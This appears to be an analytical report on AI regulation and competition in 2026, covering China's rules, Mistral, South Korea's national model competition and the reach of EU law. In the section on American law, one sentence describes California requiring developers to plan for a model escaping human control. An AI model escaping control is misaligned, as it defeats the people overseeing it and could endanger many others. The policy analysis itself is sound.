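The state also helps developers. Jernite and colleagues describe vouchers for computing power, tax concessions and subsidised loans for equipment. Public institutions sell data to companies through a system the central government regulates. A national AI fund has raised ¥60 billion ($8.2 billion) from state-owned enterprises, mostly for chips and computing infrastructure. The fund is far too small to close the capital gap with American companies, which JPMorganChase estimates spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 alone.

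### Signs of a cost

The clearest sign that the rules slowed Chinese developers is the late release of their chatbots. China's first eight approved language models, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, reached the public only in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start to heavy regulation. Baidu had presented Ernie Bot in March and offered it to invited users, so the wait for a full public launch was about five months. But Chinese developers were also behind on the technology and would have needed time to catch up even without the rules.

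Before its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong, the developer Zhipu warned investors that the rules required it to act as a gatekeeper against illegal information and that regulators might not always find it in compliance, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). A prospectus has to list every serious risk, so the warning is evidence that the rules impose a burden, but weaker evidence that the burden is large.

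There is little evidence that companies withhold models from Chinese users. Bit Wise suggested that some might launch abroad first while waiting for approval, or focus on business customers, but named no examples. A count like GovAI's for Europe would be hard to make because nobody outside the CAC can see which applications are pending.

### Whether other advantages outweigh the rules

One explanation for China's success is that talent, capital and a large home market matter more than regulation. JPMorganChase says China has a "deep bench" of AI engineers and a growing advantage in energy. Capital is a weaker explanation, because Chinese developers have much less of it than American ones.

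Regulation helped create the home market for Chinese AI companies. The interim measures let the CAC block foreign services that break Chinese rules. With American models shut out, Baidu and Alibaba could wait for approval without losing their customers to OpenAI. Mistral, by contrast, has had to follow European rules while competing with American companies for European customers.

Jernite and colleagues count twelve Chinese organisations that have trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters, against six American ones. So a country can have strict rules on public chatbots and still have many companies building large models. A heavy fixed cost of compliance would probably leave only a few large developers, but subsidies and the sharing of open-weight models may have offset it, so the count doesn't show that the cost is small.

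Chinese laboratories' complaints are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, about an AI conference in Shanghai, says that the laboratories' main grievance is now American export controls and blacklists, but Chinese executives may be reluctant to criticise their own regulator to foreign visitors.

### Whether the rules are milder than they look

The other explanation is that officials enforce the rules flexibly and change them when they get in the way. The best evidence is how the interim measures changed between the April 2023 draft and the final text three months later.

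The draft would have required all training data to comply with China's information controls. At the time, Chinese companies often built on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included websites with material that China censors. The Star reports that the rule would have delayed them by months. After companies objected, the government applied the information controls to models' public output. It also limited the measures to public services and, instead of requiring "true and accurate" training data, required companies to take effective steps to improve its quality, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

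The easing of the data export rules fits this pattern. Beijing relaxed them partly because officials couldn't keep up with the applications. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees a longer cycle, in which Beijing cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022 and then loosened its restrictions to revive growth.

But enforcement can also be stricter than the text. For filing, the interim measures refer to rules written for recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after launch. For chatbots, officials turned this into a review before launch. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies merely have to register, while Matt Sheehan compares the process to licensing because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise found that regulators can keep a model offline, which supports Sheehan's comparison.

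Flexibility also makes the rules less predictable. After a fatal crash in March 2025, regulators slowed approvals of self-driving systems that carmakers were already preparing to mass-produce.

Both explanations are partly right, but the 2023 change probably matters most. It applied the strictest content rules to products rather than to training, where they would have hurt model-building. China's case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a country that enforced strict rules on training.

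### Changes in 2026

China has finalized new rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. Providers need a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The final version again softened several of the draft's requirements but also banned virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China still has no general AI law, only drafts by legal scholars.

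A bigger change for developers may come from export policy. In October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models that companies deploy on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry promised simpler licences for open-source exports.

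Consultation ended on 15 November, but companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the proposal. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cites an account linked to state television. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said AI companies could keep selling their products as usual. So far this looks like another broadly worded rule with quick approvals, but the evidence covers only two well-known companies. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

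### American law in late 2026

The United States has no comparable approval process for chatbots, and the main duties come from state laws. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to plan for the possibility that a model escapes human control or kills many people. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection, as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The Star.

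The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025, but the law firm Goodwin (2025) expected serious legal obstacles, because it isn't clear that the federal government can override state laws without passing a law of its own. The Justice Department has also intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft bill called the "Great American AI Act", according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*.

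Trump signed another order that month, setting up a voluntary system for showing certain advanced models to the government before release. The Carnegie Endowment reports that he had cancelled a slightly stronger version two weeks earlier, hours before the signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Moriarty, when David Sacks warned that overregulation could lose the race, he meant "an FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines. China already reviews public chatbots before launch, but its officials mainly look at what a chatbot says. Their experience is therefore of little use in estimating how long it would take to test a model for dangerous abilities.

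## Building outside the two countries: Mistral and South Korea

Chinese developers have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and a home market closed to OpenAI. Developers outside China and the United States have neither. Mistral is trying to catch up mostly with private money, and South Korea with a state competition. Both face much the same limits, although their laws are quite different.

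### Mistral's money and chips

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round by a European technology company. The money would cover about ten weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at the early 2026 rate. Anthropic's planned share sale would raise at least 15 times as much as Mistral's round.

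The difference in revenue is larger still. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, and Mensch was aiming for more than €1 billion over the year. Anthropic earned that much about every two weeks in the first half of 2026.

Mistral trained its best model, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has over a hundred times as much computing power. DeepSeek's planned data centre would have about 40 times as many chips, though each is much weaker. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, called his company's 10-megawatt cluster "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

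### How good Large 4 is

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and an improved version, with downloadable parameters, on 29 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced the tests in its index two days earlier, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Model | Developer | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
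| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 |

Mistral's score comes from Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) and from a minor update of the index, so a difference of a point or two may not mean much. But the gap between Mistral and Moonshot is 20 points, larger than the gap between Moonshot and Anthropic. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36.

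Large 4 does better at coding. It scored 48% on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents, about level with GLM-5.3, and used 47% fewer tokens (words or word fragments) per task. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, based partly on a private test, FrontierCode 2.0, where Large 4 scored 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3%. But when Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own software, the October version of the DeepSeek model scored 28%, so Mistral's narrow lead may depend on the settings. Mistral also compared Large 4 with Kimi K3 and not with the stronger K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot hadn't yet released.

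A shortage of money is probably not the only reason Mistral trails the Chinese developers. Zhipu raised only about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It had earlier investors and may have raised more since, but it has still raised far less than Anthropic, and its GLM-5.3 scores at least as high as Mistral's Large 4 on both indices. State support and a protected home market probably also help the Chinese developers.

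### What Mistral says about European rules

Mensch has criticised Europe's rules for most of Mistral's existence. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, he argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. Mistral later signed the Act's code of practice, but in May 2026 Mensch was still complaining about the burden of EU rules on smaller companies.

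The most serious version of that complaint concerns data. Mistral trains in Europe, so the EU's copyright opt-outs apply directly to the copies it makes, but not to those an American competitor makes in the United States. If this leaves Mistral with worse data, its models will be weaker than you would expect from the number of chips it has. Nobody outside the company can check whether it does, because developers don't publish their datasets. Mistral could avoid some of the problem by training in a rented American data centre, but it has chosen not to.

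One reason is that European location is part of what Mistral sells. It advertises a version of Large 4 that it runs entirely itself, "under European law". Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for business continuity, because they worry about losing access to closed models. Some had just seen this happen when the American directive took Fable 5 offline in June. No government can switch off a model that a bank has already downloaded. Rules can therefore help Mistral as well as hurt it, at least with customers who care where their supplier is based.

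### The explanations for Europe's gap

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the European Commission on why Europe was falling behind economically. He found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and he estimated that the EU needed another €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. The report contains most of the current explanations for Europe's position in AI, but some of them explain Europe's lack of a frontier laboratory better than others.

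The gap in investment is the easiest to see. Stanford HAI's AI Index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. For 2024, the previous edition reported $109 billion for the United States and about $19 billion for Europe, including the UK. That ratio of between five and six to one is enough to explain why Europe has fewer large laboratories, but it doesn't explain why investors chose to put less money there.

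Draghi put much of the blame on fragmented capital markets. European households saved about €1.39 trillion in 2022, against €840 billion for American households, but they keep much of their savings in bank deposits, and national borders hinder investment of the rest. Mistral's latest round, Europe's largest in technology, fits this account because it depended on foreign investors and a public initiative. South Korea's Samsung led the round, with the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the fund as the European Commission's.

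Samsung, Nvidia, BlackRock and Andreessen Horowitz all invested in the same round, even though Mistral has to follow the GDPR and the AI Act in its home market. This is evidence against the view that regulation keeps investors away. But Mistral is unusually successful, so the round doesn't show that weaker start-ups can raise money as easily, and the GDPR studies suggest that some couldn't.

Electricity prices matter less than politicians often imply, at least for training. Draghi reported that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Running a 10-megawatt cluster around the clock for the two months that Large 4 took to train uses 14,400 megawatt-hours. If Mistral pays €100 per megawatt-hour and an American competitor pays €50, Mistral would pay about €720,000 more. Over four years, the difference would be about €17.5 million, compared with roughly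 $150 million for the chips at $40,000 each. That is a handicap, but it is too small to explain the difference between 3,800 chips and several hundred thousand. Waiting for a grid connection for a very large site could be a bigger obstacle, though less so in France, which exports electricity from its nuclear plants.

Europe also loses people and companies. Draghi found that about 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Mistral is a partial counterexample, since its three founders worked for American companies and then started their own in Paris. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300. Researchers want large computers for their experiments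 as well as high salaries, so the shortage of capital and chips probably causes some of the talent loss.

The measurable burden of regulation is small. A compliance team costing $3 million a year would use about a thousandth of Mistral's latest funding round annually. The LSE study attributed only 1.7% of Europe's research gap to regulation, though its measure leaves out privacy law. Regulation could do more damage by worsening data and preventing start-ups from forming, but that is much harder to measure. Even so, repealing all of these EU laws would not immediately add to Mistral's 3,800 chips.

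### What the EU has done since the Draghi report

The EU has acted fastest on regulation. Draghi called for a pause to the AI Act's high-risk rules in September 2025, and by July 2026 the EU had postponed them. The proposed changes to the GDPR have not advanced as far.

The money is coming more slowly. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, or about 26 times as many as the cluster that trained Large 4. Many existing plans are far smaller. For example, CNAS lists a health-focused AI centre in Galicia with a budget of $97.1 million, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in two days. Spreading money across the member states helps hospitals and universities, but it doesn't produce one cluster large enough for a frontier model.

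The Scaleup Europe Fund is the clearest case of a Draghi-style remedy reaching a model developer. The hardest reforms, such as connecting national pension and capital markets, need agreement from governments that have resisted them for decades. By September 2025, a year after Draghi's report, the European Policy Innovation Council counted 43 of the report's 383 recommendations as fully implemented.

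### South Korea's model competition

South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in 2025 to build large models from scratch, meant to match the leading American and Chinese ones. It eliminated two of them, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model, which the ministry didn't accept as original work. The ministry then added a start-up, Motif Technologies, and eliminated it in August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry plans to choose the final two early in 2027 (Park [박], 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* ["Upstage, LG and SKT reach the final stage"]).

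Motif's elimination was a surprise because its model scored highest of the four on Artificial Analysis' index. The ministry said that Motif 3 scored 47, ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China. In October, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) described the preview of Mistral Large 4 as the best model from outside the two countries, with a score of only 38. Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times in 2026, and both claims could be right if it did so between the two scores. The scores are therefore poor evidence that Motif's model is better than Mistral's. Both also predate the harder October version of the index, on which Large 4 scores 26.

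Seo (서, 2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* ("Detailed second-round scores published"), explains how the best scorer could lose. The index counted for 25 points out of 100, and a Korean set of tests for another 15. Ten outside experts gave up to 35 points for criteria such as technology, plans and effects on the wider industry. The last 25 points came from a user group of 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public. SK Telecom and LG each came first in two of the five categories and Motif in one, while Upstage advanced without coming first in any.

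A competition like this rewards models that Koreans will use, which is a reasonable aim for public money but different from reaching the frontier. The ministry seems to recognise this, as it is reviewing a separate programme for frontier-level models and may change the existing competition to fit.

Computing power is the more obvious limit. The state offered the teams around 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. Even if each team gets that many, it will have only about a quarter as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4. South Korea faces this limit even though it makes much of the memory inside such chips, and SK Telecom belongs to the same business group as the memory maker SK Hynix.

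### How much compute A.X K1 used

SK Telecom's first model in the competition, A.X K1, shows that a serious national project can be much smaller in scale than the largest training runs. CNAS publishes enough information about the model to estimate its training compute in two ways.

The usual estimate multiplies three numbers: six, the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction for a token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a small part of itself for each token. The calculation therefore counts only the 33 billion active parameters. SK Telecom trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens:

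6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The compute can also be estimated from the hardware, as a check on the first estimate. SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the total would be between 2.6 and 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is somewhat higher than the first estimate, but large mixture-of-experts models often run below 40% of peak speed, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

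The same methods give a range for the training compute of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral hasn't said how many tokens it trained the model on. With 20 trillion, twice as many as A.X K1, the formula gives about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware estimate is higher. A Blackwell chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the number format developers often use for training, so 3,800 of them running at 40% of that for two months would do about 2 × 10^25.

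| Model or legal threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with A.X K1 |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | about 2 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Best-known Chinese models of 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 | 2 times |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 | 3 to 10 times |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 5 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 10 times |
| Largest training runs of 2025 | more than 10^26 | more than 50 times |

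The EU's strictest duties for AI models begin at a compute threshold, and A.X K1 used a fifth of that amount. Mistral's Large 4 may be above or below the threshold. If it is above, Mistral is one of the few European companies subject to those duties.

A.X K1's final training run was also surprisingly close in size to those of the Chinese models of 2025, which were much nearer the frontier, so the final run can't be the main reason for the gap. A developer also uses compute for experiments, post-training and making artificial training data. The large Chinese laboratories had more practice, and they probably had far more compute for all of this other work.

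The Korean teams have also concluded that they need larger models. SK Telecom's next one, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said small models alone would hardly close the gap with the big technology companies (An and Seo [안 and 서], 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* ["LG, SKT and Upstage pass the second 'national AI' hurdle"]).

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

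South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it combines duties for risky uses with duties for very large models. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label some of its output. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and credit must manage risks and arrange human oversight. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in Korea. The Act also promises state support for research, training data and data centres.

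South Korea's safety duties for large models start at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold and about fifty times what A.X K1 used. No Korean developer seems to be close to that. The maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. The EU can fine a company at least 750 times as much for breaking its model rules.

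South Korea's AI law is too light and too recent to explain why the country is behind, which makes it a useful comparison for anyone who blames the AI Act for Europe's position. If strict AI rules were the main problem, a rich, technically advanced country without them should be clearly ahead of France. South Korea had more notable models than France in 2025, but nearly all came from one company, and neither country has a model near the top of the new index.

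The comparison is less informative about data protection, because South Korea also has a strict privacy law, which the EU has officially recognized as giving protection similar to the GDPR's. Someone who thinks privacy law is the main obstacle could cite both countries as evidence, though Japan's experience suggests that easier access to data wouldn't be enough.

### Sovereign AI in the rest of the world

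Most governments that want their own AI are attempting much less than South Korea. CNAS counts 185 sovereign AI projects, of which 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres, 32% models and 9% datasets. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 projects in 67 countries, 40% of which have only one. Spending is far more concentrated, with ten countries accounting for about 90% of the disclosed total and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

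Most of these projects are less independent than their name suggests. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. The real figures are probably higher, because some projects don't disclose whose technology they use. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, which may mean that governments are trying harder to do without foreign partners or that they are disclosing less.

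The cheapest way to build a model is to take an open-weight one and train it a little further on local text. Of the 25 projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models are becoming more common, and Alibaba's Qwen now appears in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. A government that adapts Llama or Qwen can run the adapted model without asking anyone, but it still depends on Meta or Alibaba for the next generation.

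About 40% of the model projects train from scratch, and CNAS says that all of these are far behind the frontier. Two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. They can still be good enough for a particular job, though that has little to do with joining the race. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

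### What a third frontier producer would need

One very large training run is more feasible than the gap in total spending suggests. Around 12,000 Blackwell chips, three times as many as Mistral used, could do 10^26 operations in a little over three months. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $480 million, which Mistral could pay from its latest funding round. Unlike the UAE, France and South Korea don't need an American licence for most such purchases, though the US government could change that.

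But 10^26 was the scale of the largest runs in 2025, and the leaders have since moved to larger ones. A company that wants to stay near them has to keep buying chips every year, and it needs many more for experiments and for serving users than for the training run itself. China's developers have stayed within months of the frontier in a country with over a million H100-equivalents, while Mistral's training cluster is equivalent to perhaps 10,000. A newcomer might need fewer chips than all of China has, since China's are split among many laboratories, but it would probably need at least ten times what Mistral used for Large 4.

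Investors won't pay for that indefinitely, so a third producer also needs customers. Europe has plenty, but most of the best products they can buy are American. Mistral is betting that enough of them will accept a somewhat weaker model to have control over it. That bet has looked better since the June directive, but it will look less promising if the capability gap keeps growing, especially for tasks where a weaker model fails.

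The necessary resources exist outside the United States and China, but in different countries. The UAE and Japan have announced most of the public money, while France and South Korea have some of the most capable developers. Samsung's investment in Mistral is one of the few large investments from one of these countries in a laboratory in another. Governments would find such investments harder to make than companies do, because a sovereign AI programme that funds another country's laboratory is difficult to defend at home.

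## Whether other regions can change the pace of the race

A region without a frontier developer can still try to influence the developers in the United States and China. It can set conditions for selling to its citizens, withhold something the developers need, or help the two governments agree to slow down.

A law can change a product without changing how fast the best models improve. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every four months and a new law adds two weeks of testing to each. If the researchers work on the next model during the tests, every release comes two weeks later, but the releases are still four months apart. If they have to wait for the results, the gap grows to four and a half months, and the laboratory releases about 11% fewer models a year.

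### EU rules as world rules

In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies applying EU rules worldwide. She argued that this requires the EU to have a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. Companies must also be unable to avoid the rules by moving, as when the rules depend on where the customer is. Finally, making a separate product for other markets must cost more than selling one product that meets EU rules everywhere.

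Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in a 2022 report for GovAI. They thought parts of the AI Act were likely to have this effect, particularly on large American companies with high-risk products. They also considered whether other governments would copy the law, which could spread its rules even if companies kept separate products for the EU.

Applied to frontier models, the argument goes like this:

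1. The leading developers want European customers.
2. A separate model for Europe would cost more than following EU rules everywhere.
3. Following the rules takes time or changes how developers build models.
4. So EU law can slow or steer the leaders, wherever they are.

Most of the dispute is about the cost of a separate European version. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Christoph argues that the GDPR spread because companies rebuilt the systems that store and process their data and had no reason to keep a weaker second system. On this view, an AI company can instead sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to Europeans. Iradukunda disagrees because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code would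 follow it everywhere.

Each seems right about different duties. A developer can easily write a summary of training data just for Europe. But testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons means testing the same parameters that Americans use. If the developer retrains the model because of the result, everyone gets the retrained version.

If EU rules lead developers to do more testing, they would influence what the leaders do more than how fast they move, because a developer can release a model in the United States while it finishes its European paperwork. It is hard to tell how much of the testing is due to the EU, since California and New York have their own safety laws for frontier developers.

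Privacy policies offer some evidence of how companies respond to regulation. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, compared 74 versions of developers' policies and coded 3,463 changes between them. New products and regulators' actions were the main causes of change. The policies barely mention the AI Act, and some developers replaced references to particular laws with broader phrases. OpenAI also has a separate privacy policy for Europe, as Christoph would expect. The missing references are weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because the data end in August 2025, the month the Act's duties for AI models began, and a company can change how it tests a model without mentioning it in a privacy policy.

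Other governments have copied the AI Act's treatment of high-risk uses more than its rules for models. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample, other than South Korea, that had adopted the Act's category of general-purpose models by name. Chile's government drafted a text closely modelled on the Act, but two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

### Leaving the market

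The opposite argument is that strict rules affect only the places that adopt them. Developers train their models elsewhere and can release them late in a strict market, or not at all. Europeans then wait while the leaders continue at the same pace. Meta, for example, withheld its multimodal Llama model from Europe. Vashistha (2026) also writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

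This argument works well for short delays and for models that companies give away, but less well for a company that depends on subscriptions. If we assume that a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, leaving that market would have cost the company about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than a third of what it spent on compute and infrastructure. A loss of that size could itself slow the development of new models.

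A company that left Europe would lose less during a chip shortage, because it could use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere. So far, though, the leading American developers have mostly preferred to comply. Most of them signed the EU's code of practice, and GovAI found no delayed public releases in early 2026.

A developer can leave the European market more easily than it can do without its suppliers. Without new chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea or lithography machines from the Netherlands, American companies would soon struggle to expand. Stopping chip shipments would have the fastest effect, since existing chip factories already have their lithography machines.

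Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI policy, thinks that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but that using it would be "economically suicidal". He also objects to a proposal by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, in which a coalition of countries would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He argues that every member would have a lot to gain by leaving the coalition and making its own deal with Washington.

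### Fear of falling behind

Regulation could even speed up the race. If governments loosen their rules when they fear defeat, a country that regulates and then falls behind will soon deregulate. If strict rules remove Europe as a competitor, the United States and China may each become more convinced that only one of them can win.

The US government's reasoning supports the part about fear. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), the Trump administration replaced Biden's executive order with a "light touch" approach meant to protect innovation and competitiveness. After issuing an executive order against state AI laws, the administration sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026. Trump also cited America's lead over China when he cancelled the first version of his order on testing advanced models.

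But fear of AI itself matters too, alongside fear of China. In May, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) noted that Washington's attitude might be changing because Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit unknown software flaws. A few weeks later, Anthropic withdrew two models because of an order from the government. The Hoover Institution also counted some 370 AI-related measures that American states introduced in 2026 despite the federal pressure.

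The claim about removing rivals has much less support. American officials who warn of losing the race talk about China, so it isn't clear that the exit of a European competitor that was already far behind would change their decisions. A leader with fewer rivals might also have less reason to hurry.

The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems is the clearest case of a government loosening regulation partly out of concern for competitiveness. The delay may help Europeans use AI sooner, but it left the duties on model developers in place and gives frontier laboratories little reason to build faster.

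### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that trying to constrain frontier developers through foreign regulation is ineffective and now does harm. He addresses people who work on AI safety in middle powers, meaning countries outside the United States and China that have some weight in AI.

He accepts much of Bradford's economics. If a market is vital and developers can't feasibly make a separate product for it, he says, a rule about selling a model is in effect a rule about developing it. But he doubts that the EU could enforce such a rule once it became a burden, because developers would ask the US government for help. He thinks the GDPR succeeded because officials could build it up quietly, before technology regulation became a major political issue. AI is now too prominent for that, and the US government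 watches closely for foreign attempts to control American companies.

Leicht argues that the attempt also does harm. Americans who want safety rules have to defend themselves against the charge of importing "European-style" regulation, and governments in middle powers stop listening to people who ask them to use scarce diplomatic leverage on a global cause. He concludes that safety advocates should work on defences against misuse, the economic effects of AI and national strategy.

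Some of Leicht's argument has become testable since he wrote it. The Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2026 but had announced no fine or recall by late November, so nobody knows whether it would persist against serious American opposition. His point about repeated delays applies to the high-risk rules but not to the model duties, which he acknowledges are least affected by the AI Act's weaknesses.

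His claim about harm in the United States is harder to check. California adopted its frontier AI law more than a year after the EU adopted the AI Act, and New York followed, so the association with Europe didn't prevent such laws at the state level. It could still have made them harder to pass in Congress.

*Middle powers in AI governance*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that several countries could influence developers everywhere by setting the same conditions for market access, provided that compliance was reasonably easy. This partly answers Leicht's objection, because a company has less reason to complain to Washington about a requirement it can easily meet. But such a requirement probably wouldn't slow any developer down.

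Leicht has since proposed that allied democracies build frontier models themselves. He puts the cost at something like $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, who interviewed him. JPMorganChase thinks American companies spent close to that much on AI in 2025 alone. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj replies that middle powers could begin with a less daunting joint project, and that betting everything on frontier models would be a mistake if AI splits into specialised models.

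A third producer could affect the pace even without taking the lead. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht imagines one that stays four months behind and gives its models away. American companies would have only four months to sell a new capability before a free version appeared, and governments would have the same time to prepare for its misuse. The leading companies might slow down because they earned less, or hurry because they had less time to sell. They already face much the same pressure from Chinese open-weight developers, so another follower might not change much.

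### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Schwab and colleagues examined how much law middle powers have for general-purpose models. They chose 19 countries and the EU, and checked laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. A jurisdiction qualified if, by outside estimates, no developer based there had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. France and Canada were borderline because of Mistral and Cohere, but both qualified.

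The researchers also wanted countries from different regions whose languages they could mostly read, so the sample includes Kenya, Peru and Switzerland as well as Japan, India and the UK. They scored each jurisdiction on criteria such as economic weight, computing infrastructure and diplomacy to check that the sample covered a wide range. The sample isn't random, so its percentages don't describe middle powers in general.

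They found 382 provisions on assessing risks, testing models, banning uses or abilities, or reporting serious incidents. Only 85 of them, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the 85, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea eight. About half of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Most of the binding provisions don't apply to the companies that build models. All 12 British provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on a model developer. Brazil's are in criminal, judicial and electoral rules. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

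The study is inconsistent about whether any country outside the EU requires developers to test their models. Its abstract says none does, but its detailed findings count an article of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a requirement. Even counting South Korea, only two legal systems in the sample have one.

The EU and South Korea would also apply their rules to different models. South Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and the safety duties apply above it only if the model is also state of the art and poses severe risks. Above the EU's threshold, a developer can still argue that its model is an exception. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds would have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea, so the two can't yet act as one large market.

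The laws also do not limit how fast AI can advance. The researchers counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern how people use AI and 24 concern what a system can do. None of them sets a measurable level of capability at which it takes effect, so a developer could comply with them all and still train a much more capable model next year.

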